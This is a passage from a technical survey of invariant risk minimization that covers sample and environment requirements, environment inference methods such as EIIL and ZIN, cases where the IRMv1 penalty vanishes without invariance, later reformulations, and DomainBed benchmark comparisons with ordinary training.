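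*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) likewise finds that fewer environments than its general condition requires can be enough if the spurious variation is structured or has few dimensions. In its setting, environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If that shift is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires that spurious features not exactly make up for an invariant feature that the model leaves out.

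### When IRM needs more data than ERM, and when it is worth it

These results assume unlimited data. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculated how many examples are enough for each method. The table gives their bounds for choosing among $H$ candidate predictors with failure probability $\delta$. The risk may exceed the minimum by up to $\nu$, and the squared-gradient penalty may reach about $\varepsilon$. $L$ and $L'$ bound the loss and its derivative with respect to the head.

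| Kind of shift | ERM | IRM | Reaches the right predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ | the larger of $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4H}{\delta}$ and $\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac2\delta$ | both |
| Spurious features that are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ | $\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ | only IRM |

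Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, neither IRM nor ERM has a clear advantage. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the first IRM bound is only 4% higher than ERM's. In the second row, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious features, and more data does not change that. IRM comes within about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the causal weights. Halving that distance requires dividing $\varepsilon$ by four and using sixteen times as many examples.

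IRM's advantage also depends on having enough environments. The result assumes general position for rank 1, the most demanding case. If the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in its causes, the required number of environments grows like $n^p$ for $n$ inputs, so a quadratic relation with 100 inputs needs on the order of 10,000 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on four versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 examples. In the covariate-shift version, where they linked colour to label by keeping some images and dropping others, the two methods had similar errors. IRM did better in the other three, but when a hidden common cause linked colour and label, its test error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing. They also point out that in many datasets of human-labelled images, the label may not cause any of the image's features, because people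 assign the label by looking at the image. On such data, ERM may need only more examples, not multiple environments.

Patel finds that in the related search over subsets of variables, the number of candidate variables adds only a logarithmic term to the required sample size. The larger term comes from estimating how $Y$ depends on each subset. The non-invariant subsets must also violate invariance by a clear margin.

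### Optimality without linear models

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, drop the linear model. They consider every possible environment in which the distribution of $Y$ given some part $X_1$ of the input stays the same. They define invariance by this whole distribution, not just its mean, and prove that the solution to the two-level IRM problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

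- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of $X_1$. Data without any patients over 80 would violate this if age is a cause.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$, so that it can keep all the information in $X_1$.
- For regression, the density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous. For classification, at least two labels are possible at every value of $X_1$.

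The user can ensure the third condition by making the representation large. The first condition is the main difficulty because it assumes that the training environments are diverse enough. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody knows what would guarantee this condition in their general setting. They also assume that training solves the two-level problem exactly, so their theorem does not cover IRMv1.

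Different environments can also call for different kinds of invariance. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three. IRM's kind keeps the label's distribution the same given the features. Behnam and Wang argue that when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the features' distribution should instead be the same given the label, and that in a third structure it should be the same without conditioning on the label. Enforcing the wrong kind discards useful information. Their method uses the data to choose among the three, but it makes a stronger assumption than IRM does, namely that the environments vary in the distribution of the inputs, of the inputs given the label, and of the label given the inputs.

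### Inferring environments from a model's errors

Often nobody has recorded the environments. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes they are unknown because clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata about their sources.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed recovering a useful split from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

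1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 or 2, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model relies only on a spurious feature, the best split puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On Colored MNIST, colour then matches the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, compared with 80% and 90% in the original environments. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both, because the colour errors are independent of the shape. Splitting by label would make shape useless too, but that split does not maximise the penalty, because the derivatives for red and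 green digits cancel when the colour model is well calibrated.

EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy on Colored MNIST without environment labels, while IRM reached 65.5% with them and ERM reached 13.8%. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO reached 84.6% using the true groups. On a dataset of online comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. For the comments dataset, Creager and colleagues chose the settings for all methods by worst-group validation accuracy, so the validation data still needed group labels.

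EIIL depends on the reference model learning a spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in Colored MNIST, which is usually 25%. Below 10%, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM learns shape and does well. EIIL then builds environments in which shape looks unstable, so it fails. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model that was not fully trained, probably because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

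### Why pooled data is not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can solve this problem in general from inputs and labels alone. Their example has two yes-or-no features. In the pooled data, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two different histories produce exactly these data:

- $X_1$ matches 75% of the time in both environments, and $X_2$ matches 80% in one and 90% in the other.
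- $X_2$ matches 85% of the time in both environments, and $X_1$ matches 80% in one and 70% in the other.

The invariant feature is $X_1$ in the first history and $X_2$ in the second. Since the pooled distributions are identical, a method that uses only pooled data must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. Lin and colleagues show that a similar alternative history exists for any such dataset.

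The first history is Colored MNIST, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. Lin and colleagues also built the second, in which colour is the feature to rely on. In both test environments, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape invariant (%) | Test accuracy, colour invariant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
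| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL's success on the original task therefore depends on the assumption that ERM prefers the spurious feature, which is true in that task.

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose is to record some additional information $Z$ with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that uses only $Z$ to divide the examples among $K$ environments. Its objective is

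$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\big[R_k(w\circ\Phi)-R_k(w_k\circ\Phi)\big],$$

where $R$ is the pooled risk and $R_k$ counts each example's loss in proportion to its share in environment $k$. The bracket measures how much a separate head $w_k$ would improve on the shared one. The number of environments had little effect on accuracy in their tests, and they normally used two. This does not contradict the thresholds above, because $\rho$ can adapt to each new representation, whereas fixed environments stay the same whatever combination of spurious features the model finds.

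Under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the invariant features if two conditions hold, and it can fail if either is violated. First, once the invariant features are known, no split based on $Z$ may provide further information about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ must show that the feature's relation to the label changes. The first condition rules out using a direct cause or effect of the label as $Z$, and it rules out assigning each example to an environment freely, as EIIL does. The proofs cover feature selection and linear representations, but not general networks.

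Two of their experiments illustrate the conditions. One task was to detect smiles in celebrity photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, but ZIN had no gender labels. With one other annotation as $Z$, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. The other task was to classify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$, 62.5% with climate as $Z$, and 58.3% with ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate than with location to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

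### Inferred and synthetic environments since 2025

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) combines inferred environments with a learned penalty weight. A small network sets the weight and is trained to increase the penalty, while the main model is trained to reduce it. On the smile task, this raised ZIN's worst-case accuracy from 60.3% to 69.0%, still below the 74.1% for IRM with gender labels. EIIL reached 72.4%, well above ZIN, whereas in Lin and colleagues' tests it reached 50.5%, well below ZIN. In the 2025 tests, EIIL also received the seven annotations and all methods used features from a pre-trained network, so the choice between EIIL and ZIN seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

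Other recent methods have goals other than finding the invariant features. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) sorts recorded trajectories into environments without knowing how many there are. It searches for the assignment with the lowest loss, while EIIL and ZIN search for the one that most exposes the model's reliance on unstable features. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) uses the existence of invariant features only as motivation, and its guarantees do not require such features to exist.

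*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) starts from a single data source and uses an orthogonality assumption in place of differences between environments. It checks whether the mean squared error is the same at every predicted value. With several real environments, the check applies within each one, and the error may differ between them, so unequal label noise is not a problem. In the three-variable example, the best regression on the spurious feature $X_2$ passes the check in either environment alone, which is why a single source needs the extra assumption. The regression's weight differs between the two environments, so no single rule based on $X_2$ passes in both.

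*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking whether constructed environments are useful by measuring how much the inputs reveal about the environment. It considers the penalty inoperative if no single feature carries at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment. This test is too strict for IRM. In Colored MNIST, the two training environments have the same mix of digits and colours, so neither shape nor colour alone reveals the environment. The environments differ in how colour relates to the label, which a test of individual input features cannot detect.

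## When a small penalty does not mean invariance

A predictor can rely on a spurious feature and still have an IRMv1 penalty close to zero. The original IRM constraint compares the classifier head with every other possible head on the full distribution of each environment. IRMv1 checks only one derivative per environment on the training data. Several kinds of predictor pass the IRMv1 test and fail the original one, and most reformulations of IRM try to exclude one of these kinds.

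### Zero penalty with a spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues found the simplest case by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1. The first bit, $X_1$, stands for the digit's shape and equals $Y$ 90% of the time in every environment. The second, $X_2$, stands for colour and equals $Y$ 80% of the time in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 10% in the test environment. Shape is a better predictor than colour even in training, unlike in the original task.

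Let the predictor be $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ and the loss half the squared error. Write $r=0.8$ for the average of $X_1Y$, and $s$ for the average of $X_2Y$, which is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second. The derivative that IRMv1 penalises is

$$g=w_1^2+w_2^2+2rs\,w_1w_2-r\,w_1-s\,w_2.$$

It must be zero for both values of $s$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2r\,w_1w_2=w_2$, so either $w_2=0$ or $w_1=1/(2r)=0.625$. With $w_2=0$, the solutions are the null predictor and the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$. With $w_1=0.625$, there are two more solutions, $w_2=\pm0.331$, and both use colour.

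| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss in the two training environments | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.150 and 0.161 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.180 and 0.180 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty weight | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.151 and 0.167 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 picks the zero-penalty predictor with the lowest training loss, and that predictor uses colour more than ERM does. As the penalty weight grows, the solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to this one, so a stronger penalty makes the test loss worse. (The paper gives ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the predictor it prints has a loss of 0.30.)

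The penalty is zero because two errors cancel. When shape and colour are both 1, the predictor outputs 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape is 1 and colour is −1, it outputs 0.29, but the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. So it is overconfident when the features agree and underconfident when they disagree. Multiplying all outputs by one number reduces one error but increases the other, and the derivative with respect to that number is zero because these effects on the loss cancel. A more flexible head could correct the errors separately, and would need different corrections in each environment.

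Adding more environments of this kind would leave the predictor's penalty at zero, because the derivative is linear in $s$ and so is zero everywhere if it is zero at two values. The extra solutions exist only if the label noise is low enough that $r^2>\tfrac12$, which means that shape disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time. In the standard Colored MNIST, the task on which IRMv1 became known, the figure is 25%, so the extra solutions do not exist there. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, the threshold is 7.7%.

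On actual images, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly in this setting. The failure became clearer when they gave the network separate branches for shape and colour.

### Repairing the relaxation

All three predictors in the table give the same yes-or-no answers, because shape always has the larger weight, so all three are 90% accurate in every environment. A benchmark that reports only accuracy can therefore miss this failure, as Huh and Baidya (2022) point out in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. In their version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise, IRMv1 reached 91% test accuracy and their own method 90%, but the test risk was 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for their method.

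Their method, MRI, changes the condition. Let $o$ be the predictor's output. With squared error, the original IRM constraint requires the average label to equal $o$ at every value of $o$, so the averages agree across environments. The relaxed condition requires only $\mathbb{E}[oY]=\mathbb{E}[o^2]$, and both sides can change from one environment to the next. The practical version of MRI instead requires $\mathbb{E}[oY]$ to be the same in every environment.

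In the two-bit example, $\mathbb{E}[oY]=0.8w_1+s\,w_2$, which is constant only if $w_2=0$. The best remaining predictor is $0.8X_1$, the one IRM selects. The MRI penalty contains no derivative, so it takes about as little computation as V-REx.

The drawback is that MRI makes a stronger assumption, that the label and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. This assumption fails in the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 or 20. For weights $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$, $\mathbb{E}[oY]$ is $\sigma^2(a+2b)$, so the condition requires $a=-2b$. The best predictor of that form always outputs zero. MRI therefore fails on this example, which motivated IRM, although it succeeds on the one where IRMv1 fails.

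Even an exact solution to the original IRM problem involves choosing among invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues constructed two features, each with values −1, 0 and 1, such that the average label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature's value in every environment. The first feature is non-zero two thirds of the time in every environment. The second is non-zero more often in the training environments, so IRM selects it. But in some other environments the second feature is almost always zero, and the predictor based on it is hardly better than a constant.

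Enforcing the constraints exactly also fails on finite samples. In another two-bit example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates by half a percentage point or less, as sampling noise might. Only the null predictor then satisfied the IRMv1 constraints exactly. With a moderate penalty weight, the noise made little difference, but above some weight the solution dropped abruptly to zero. So a user can't simply raise the weight until the penalty vanishes.

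### Invariant only near the training data

Non-linear networks create a different problem, because they can behave one way on inputs similar to the training data and another way elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed such a predictor. In their model, the spurious features of each environment form two Gaussian clouds, one per class, with centres at $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. If there are 100 spurious features, each with variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from the centre of its cloud.

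Now draw a ball of radius 14.1 around every centre. If an input's spurious features lie inside a ball, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside the balls it outputs everything, and the head is the one that ERM would choose. In general, for balls of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ in $d$ dimensions, the share of training inputs outside them is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d\min(\varepsilon-1,(\varepsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

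With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=2$, this is about four in a million. A training set of 50,000 images would most likely contain no such input. The squared gradient in the penalty is smaller still, because it shrinks roughly in proportion to $p^2$.

Suppose a new environment has its centres at least 20 units from the centres of the balls. With two training environments, fewer than one in ten million of the new environment's inputs fall inside a ball, so the predictor behaves like ERM on practically all of them. If the new environment also reverses the spurious correlation strongly enough, the predictor gets more than 97% of its answers wrong. Swapping the two clouds would not cause this, because the balls surround both centres.

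This proves that a bad predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find one, and little in training would push a network to draw balls around clouds. Still, the proof means that a small penalty on the training data can't guarantee invariance elsewhere, however much data each cloud contains. The same predictor also has a small penalty under V-REx and similar methods.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM works only where the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and that ERM would do well there anyway. Colored MNIST is a counterexample to the claim about ERM. Every combination of shape and colour occurs in both training environments, so there are no unfamiliar inputs on which a predictor could behave differently. But the test environment lies far outside the range of the training environments, and ERM fails on it. Overlap between the inputs can therefore be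 enough to give IRM an advantage. Kamath and colleagues also note that Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction relies on environments that barely overlap.

### Rare features and the Gram matrix

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, trace the tiny penalty in this construction to the Gram matrix of the features, $G_e=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the shared head and the best head for environment $e$. With squared error, there are three ways to measure how bad the shared head is:

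| Measure | Formula | Value for a rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between heads | $\|\Delta\|^2$ | 1 |
| Excess risk | $\Delta^\top G_e\Delta$ | 0.001 |
| IRM's gradient penalty, divided by four | $\|G_e\Delta\|^2$ | 0.000001 |

The last column assumes that the feature equals 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, and that its weight is off by 1. The gradient penalty is proportional to the square of the feature's frequency, so rarely active features add almost nothing to it. Features that the network has scaled down also add very little.

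Khezeli and colleagues propose IRMv2, which uses the excess risk as the penalty. At each step, it solves a least-squares problem for every environment, combines the solutions into one shared head, and measures how much worse that head does than each environment's own solution. They prove that IRMv2 finds an invariant predictor in a linear model if there are enough sufficiently varied environments.

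This does not remove the non-linear counterexample. The features outside the balls are active on four inputs in a million, so the excess risk is also tiny. It shrinks in proportion to $p$ instead of $p^2$, but a predictor that is nearly optimal on all the training data has low excess risk by definition.

The new penalty has its own flaw. Suppose the representation in the three-variable example outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$. IRMv2 refits the head at every step, and the new head cancels any change in $c$. The penalty is therefore 0.0089 in one environment and 0.0047 in the other for every nonzero $c$, and it drops to zero only at $c = 0$. Because shrinking the spurious feature doesn't lower the penalty until the feature is gone, gradient descent has no slope to follow, whereas the gradient penalty gives it one.

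Least squares also needs more examples than features. With a batch of 32 images and 2,048 network features, a perfect fit is possible in every environment, so the per-environment heads would carry no information. The method is also limited to squared error. A variant that takes less compute keeps IRMv1 but divides its penalty by the sum of a constant and the Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

In Khezeli and colleagues' tests, IRMv2 was the only method to do better than guessing on one linear classification task. But a model trained on data without the spurious correlation failed on the same task, which makes the result hard to interpret. On four image benchmarks, IRMv2 averaged 76.8%, compared with 77.0% for ERM.

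### Memorised training data

Large networks can make the penalty vanish in a more ordinary way, by fitting every training example. With squared error, a network that outputs exactly the right label for each example has a derivative of exactly zero in every environment. With cross-entropy, suppose the network gives every correct answer a logit of size 10. The derivative for each example is then

$$-\frac{10}{1+e^{10}}\approx-0.00045,$$

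and the penalty is about 0.0000002. Even a penalty weight of 100,000 adds only 0.02 to the objective.

This calculation does not depend on which features the network uses. A network can classify most Colored MNIST images by colour and memorise the exceptions, which makes the penalty close to zero on the training images. The penalty would be larger on new images from the same environments. If the network follows colour with logits of size 10 on images it has not seen, the derivative is about 2 in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and about 1 where it is right 90% of the time. Squaring these gives penalties of about 4 and 1. Measuring the penalty on held-out images therefore takes little compute and can reveal memorisation, but the check would stop working if the network were trained on those images too.

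In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) give indirect evidence that the penalty can be small without invariance. When they halved the Colored MNIST training data to 12,500 images per environment, IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 66.9% to 58.5%, while its training penalty stayed near zero. V-REx's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 61.3%. Memorisation is a plausible cause, though smaller samples also make comparisons between environments noisier.

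Bayesian versions of IRM replace the single head with a probability distribution over heads. They fit one distribution to all the data and another to each environment, then compare how well the two do in that environment. A single head that fits exactly then counts for less, because nearby heads that the data also allow will make different errors. The method has to sample or approximate these distributions during training. It can't help much if the representation has already separated the training examples so widely that all plausible heads classify them correctly.

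Sparse versions of invariant risk minimisation limit how many features or connections the network may use and learn which to keep. A smaller network has less room to memorise exceptions, so the penalty stays informative for longer. Learning which to keep adds parameters, and the user must choose the limit, which may exclude invariant features if it is too tight. Sparsity by itself also does not favour invariant features. On Colored MNIST, a network allowed only one feature would have the lowest training loss by keeping colour.

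### Conflict between the loss and the penalty

Even where the penalty identifies the right predictor, training may not reach it. At any minimum of the IRMv1 objective, the gradient of the risk and the weighted gradient of the penalty are equal and opposite. Any small step that reduces the risk therefore increases the penalty, and vice versa, so the result depends on the balance between them and on the path training took. The warm-up experiments on Colored MNIST showed how large this effect can be.

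Huh and Baidya followed the path of gradient descent in a regression problem with one invariant and one spurious feature. The problem has the same equations as the two-bit example with $r=0.75$, so four predictors have zero penalty: the invariant one, the null predictor and two that use the spurious feature. From most starting points, gradient descent on the IRMv1 objective did not reach the invariant predictor. MRI reached it from every starting point, because its constraint leaves a single minimum. On images, IRMv1 often collapsed to an output of zero, even with a warm-up.

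Part of the remedy is a standard tool from constrained optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian. It adds a multiplier for each environment:

$$\text{average risk}+\mu\sum_eg_e^2+\sum_ek_eg_e.$$

Here $g_e$ is the IRMv1 derivative, and the multiplier $k_e$ accumulates its past values. If a derivative stays positive, its multiplier keeps growing until training reduces the derivative. A moderate $\mu$ of about 10 is then enough, and the method stores only one extra number per environment. Adding the multipliers raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 23% to 66% on Colored MNIST, and from 52% to 77% on a task with shapes and textures. MRI reached 86% on the second task, the same as a model trained without the spurious correlation.

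The multipliers don't work in every case. At the invariant predictor in the three-variable example, the total risk has a slope of −60 along the spurious weight, but the IRMv1 derivatives have a slope of zero in that direction. No finite multiplier can balance the two, so the multipliers would keep growing.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* treats the conflict as a problem with several objectives. Its method, PAIR, keeps the ERM loss and the penalties separate and adjusts their weights during training to approach a chosen trade-off. This requires a separate gradient for each objective. PAIR also combines the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, which fixes the failure in the two-bit example because the misleading predictor has unequal training losses of 0.151 and 0.167, while the invariant predictor has a loss of 0.180 in both environments.

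Combining the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties is less helpful when label noise varies. In the three-variable example, the invariant predictor has an IRMv1 penalty of 0 and a V-REx penalty of 25. The rule $\hat Y=X_2$, which uses the spurious feature, has an IRMv1 penalty of 8 and a V-REx penalty of 0. If the V-REx weight is more than about a third of the IRMv1 weight, the spurious rule has the lower total penalty, and better balancing during training can't correct that ranking.

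Learning the features before applying the invariance penalty avoids some of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues train several networks in turn, each on data reweighted so that the features found so far no longer suffice. They then train one network to reproduce all of these features and apply the penalty last, so that it can select among features that already exist. The method multiplies the training time by the number of rounds. It also leaves the penalties unchanged, so they may still fail to keep the network at the right solution.

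### IRM as a game

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original constraint but changes how training looks for a solution. Each environment has its own head, and the model predicts with the average of all the heads. Training updates the heads in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment while the others stay fixed. The heads are at a Nash equilibrium when changing any one of them alone would not lower the risk in its environment.

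These equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. Suppose there are $m$ environments and some head $w'$ would do better than the current average in environment $e$. Changing that environment's own head to $m w'$ minus the sum of the other heads would make the average equal to $w'$. At an equilibrium no such improvement exists, so the average is optimal in every environment. The argument holds for non-linear heads as long as sums and multiples of heads are also allowed, so it avoids IRMv1's mistake in the two-bit example.

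The method needs only ordinary gradients and one extra head per environment, but nothing guarantees that it converges. Take a single spurious feature whose best weight is 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, and start both heads at zero:

| Update | First head | Second head | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second head | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| First head | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
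| Second head | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

The average alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever, while the heads drift apart. No equilibrium exists until the representation drops the feature.

Ahuja and colleagues saw similar oscillations on coloured images of clothing. Training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the average head relied on colour, and about 75%, when it mostly did not. They stopped training in the low-accuracy phase, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. Someone who did not already know that the more accurate phase was the wrong one would have no reason to stop there. On Colored MNIST, the version of the game with fixed features reached 59.9% and IRMv1 reached 62.8%, though the game's results varied much less between runs. Memorisation remains a problem because heads that fit all the training data perfectly are also at an equilibrium.

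### Meta-learned IRM

Meta-IRM, a method from Bae and colleagues, also avoids the fixed scalar head. It takes a training step on one environment, measures the resulting network's risk in another, and then changes the original parameters to lower that risk. With small steps, this rewards agreement between the environments' gradients, as IDGM does. Meta-IRM also penalises the standard deviation of the measured risks, much as V-REx penalises their variance.

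One or a few steps on one environment do not find the best head there, so Bae and colleagues overstate what meta-IRM does when they describe it as solving the two-level IRM problem without simplification. At the invariant predictor in the three-variable example, both environments' gradients point towards greater use of $X_2$, so meta-IRM with small steps would move in that direction.

On Colored MNIST, meta-IRM reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for IRMv1, and it reached 68.3% with half the data. Differentiating through the training step requires double backpropagation through the whole network. A first-order version avoids this but reached only 59.1%. When Bae and colleagues added a second spurious feature, a small patch in the corner of the image, IRMv1 fell to 13.4% and meta-IRM to 54.5%. Meta-IRM's result was barely above chance, so it avoided the spurious features but did not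 learn much from the digits. If a network fits every training example perfectly, its gradients are zero, so the inner step changes nothing and meta-IRM makes no correction.

### Compression, total variation and extrapolation

IB-IRM, the information bottleneck version of IRM, also penalises the amount of information the features carry, usually through their variance. It addresses cases where the invariant features already determine the label, so several representations satisfy the IRM constraint. Representations that also carry a redundant spurious feature then get a higher penalty. Computing variances takes almost no time, but a network can reduce them by scaling down its features and scaling up the weights of its head. Compression also favours simple features, and a spurious feature such as colour is often simpler than shape. In Huh and Baidya's tests on shapes and textures, IB-IRM did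 significantly worse than MRI.

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, connect IRM to a technique for removing noise from images. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its whole domain. Lai and Wang interpret IRM's penalty as the total variation of the risk as the head changes, with squared slopes. They propose averaging the absolute slopes and squaring the result:

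$$\text{IRMv1: }\ \frac1m\sum_eg_e^2\qquad\qquad\text{new version: }\ \Big(\frac1m\sum_e|g_e|\Big)^2.$$

In image processing, penalising absolute slopes preserves sharp edges better than penalising squared ones. In invariant risk minimisation, switching from squared to absolute derivatives mainly affects how the penalty treats uneven violations. Derivatives of 0.6 and 0.6 give a penalty of 0.36 under both formulas. Derivatives of 0 and 1.2 give 0.72 under the squared formula and 0.36 under the absolute one, so the absolute formula penalises a single unusual environment less.

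Both penalties are zero for exactly the same predictors, including the misleading one in the two-bit example and any that has memorised its training data. The theory also assumes that the features are uncorrelated with the environment, which is close to what training is supposed to achieve. In the 2025 minimax version by Wang, Lai and Zhong, a second network sets the penalty weight, so the user doesn't have to choose it, but training must alternate between two problems. Changing the weight doesn't help when the penalty is zero, because their product is still zero.

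Distribution extrapolation, another proposal from 2025, adds artificial shifts to the IRM penalty, because the ordinary penalty weakens when the environments are too similar or the network is too large. In Colored MNIST, for example, the IRMv1 derivatives for the ideal pooled rule are +0.058 and −0.058 in the training environments. Weighting these environments by 8 and −7, as REx can, gives a derivative of 0.87 and a penalty 225 times as large as in either one. The shape rule's derivative stays at zero. But if both training derivatives are zero, so is every weighted combination of them. This kind of extrapolation can therefore amplify small differences between environments, but it cannot recover a difference that memorisation has already removed from the training data.

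## What experiments show about accuracy

Each team that proposes a method picks its own network, datasets and way of tuning, so published accuracies are hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also worked on the original IRM paper, tested nine methods under identical conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), including IRM and ordinary training (ERM). They found that ordinary training did about as well as any other method.

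### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets. Two are artificial, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, and the environments in Rotated MNIST differ in how far the digits are turned. In the other five, the environments are photo collections (VLCS), camera locations (TerraIncognita) or styles such as photographs, cartoons and sketches (PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet). DomainBed holds out each environment in turn, trains on the rest and averages the test accuracies. It tries each method with 20 random settings per test environment. On the five real datasets, every method uses the same large network, ResNet-50, and the same random cropping, flipping and recolouring of images. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks.

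ERM tuned in this way beat the best published result on all four datasets they compared. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method, and on Office-Home 67.5% against 65.5%. They suspect that the gains came from the larger network, the augmentation and the careful tuning, so some earlier methods had probably looked good because they were compared with a weak version of ERM. When all nine methods used the same network and augmentation and were tuned as carefully, none raised the average accuracy more than one point above ERM's.

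Shi and colleagues later ran Fish, the first-order method that trains on one environment after another, under the same rules:

| Dataset | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Fish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 85.5 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
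| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 42.7 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.1 |

Fish's lead over ERM is too small to be meaningful. It is about 0.04 points when calculated from the seven individual scores, and reported ERM averages vary by more than that. *SAND-mask* lists 66.6% for ERM on the same benchmark. IRM trails ERM almost entirely because of DomainNet. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 71.1% and ERM 71.3%.

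### Choosing a model without the test environment

An accuracy of 52% on Colored MNIST is close to chance, but it is an average over three test environments, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 10% environment is the test, the best rule for the pooled training data uses colour and gets 10% right. When either of the others is the test, the training data includes the 10% environment, so colour matches the label only 45% or 50% of the time in the pooled data. The best rule then uses shape and gets 75% right. These three scores average 53%, close to what all nine methods scored. A network that always used shape would score 75%.

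These scores depend on how DomainBed chooses among the 20 networks that each method produces. For the table above, it chose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. In the difficult test, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of those images and shape for 75%. A network trained by the penalty to ignore colour therefore scores lower on them than one that relies on colour, and DomainBed discards it.

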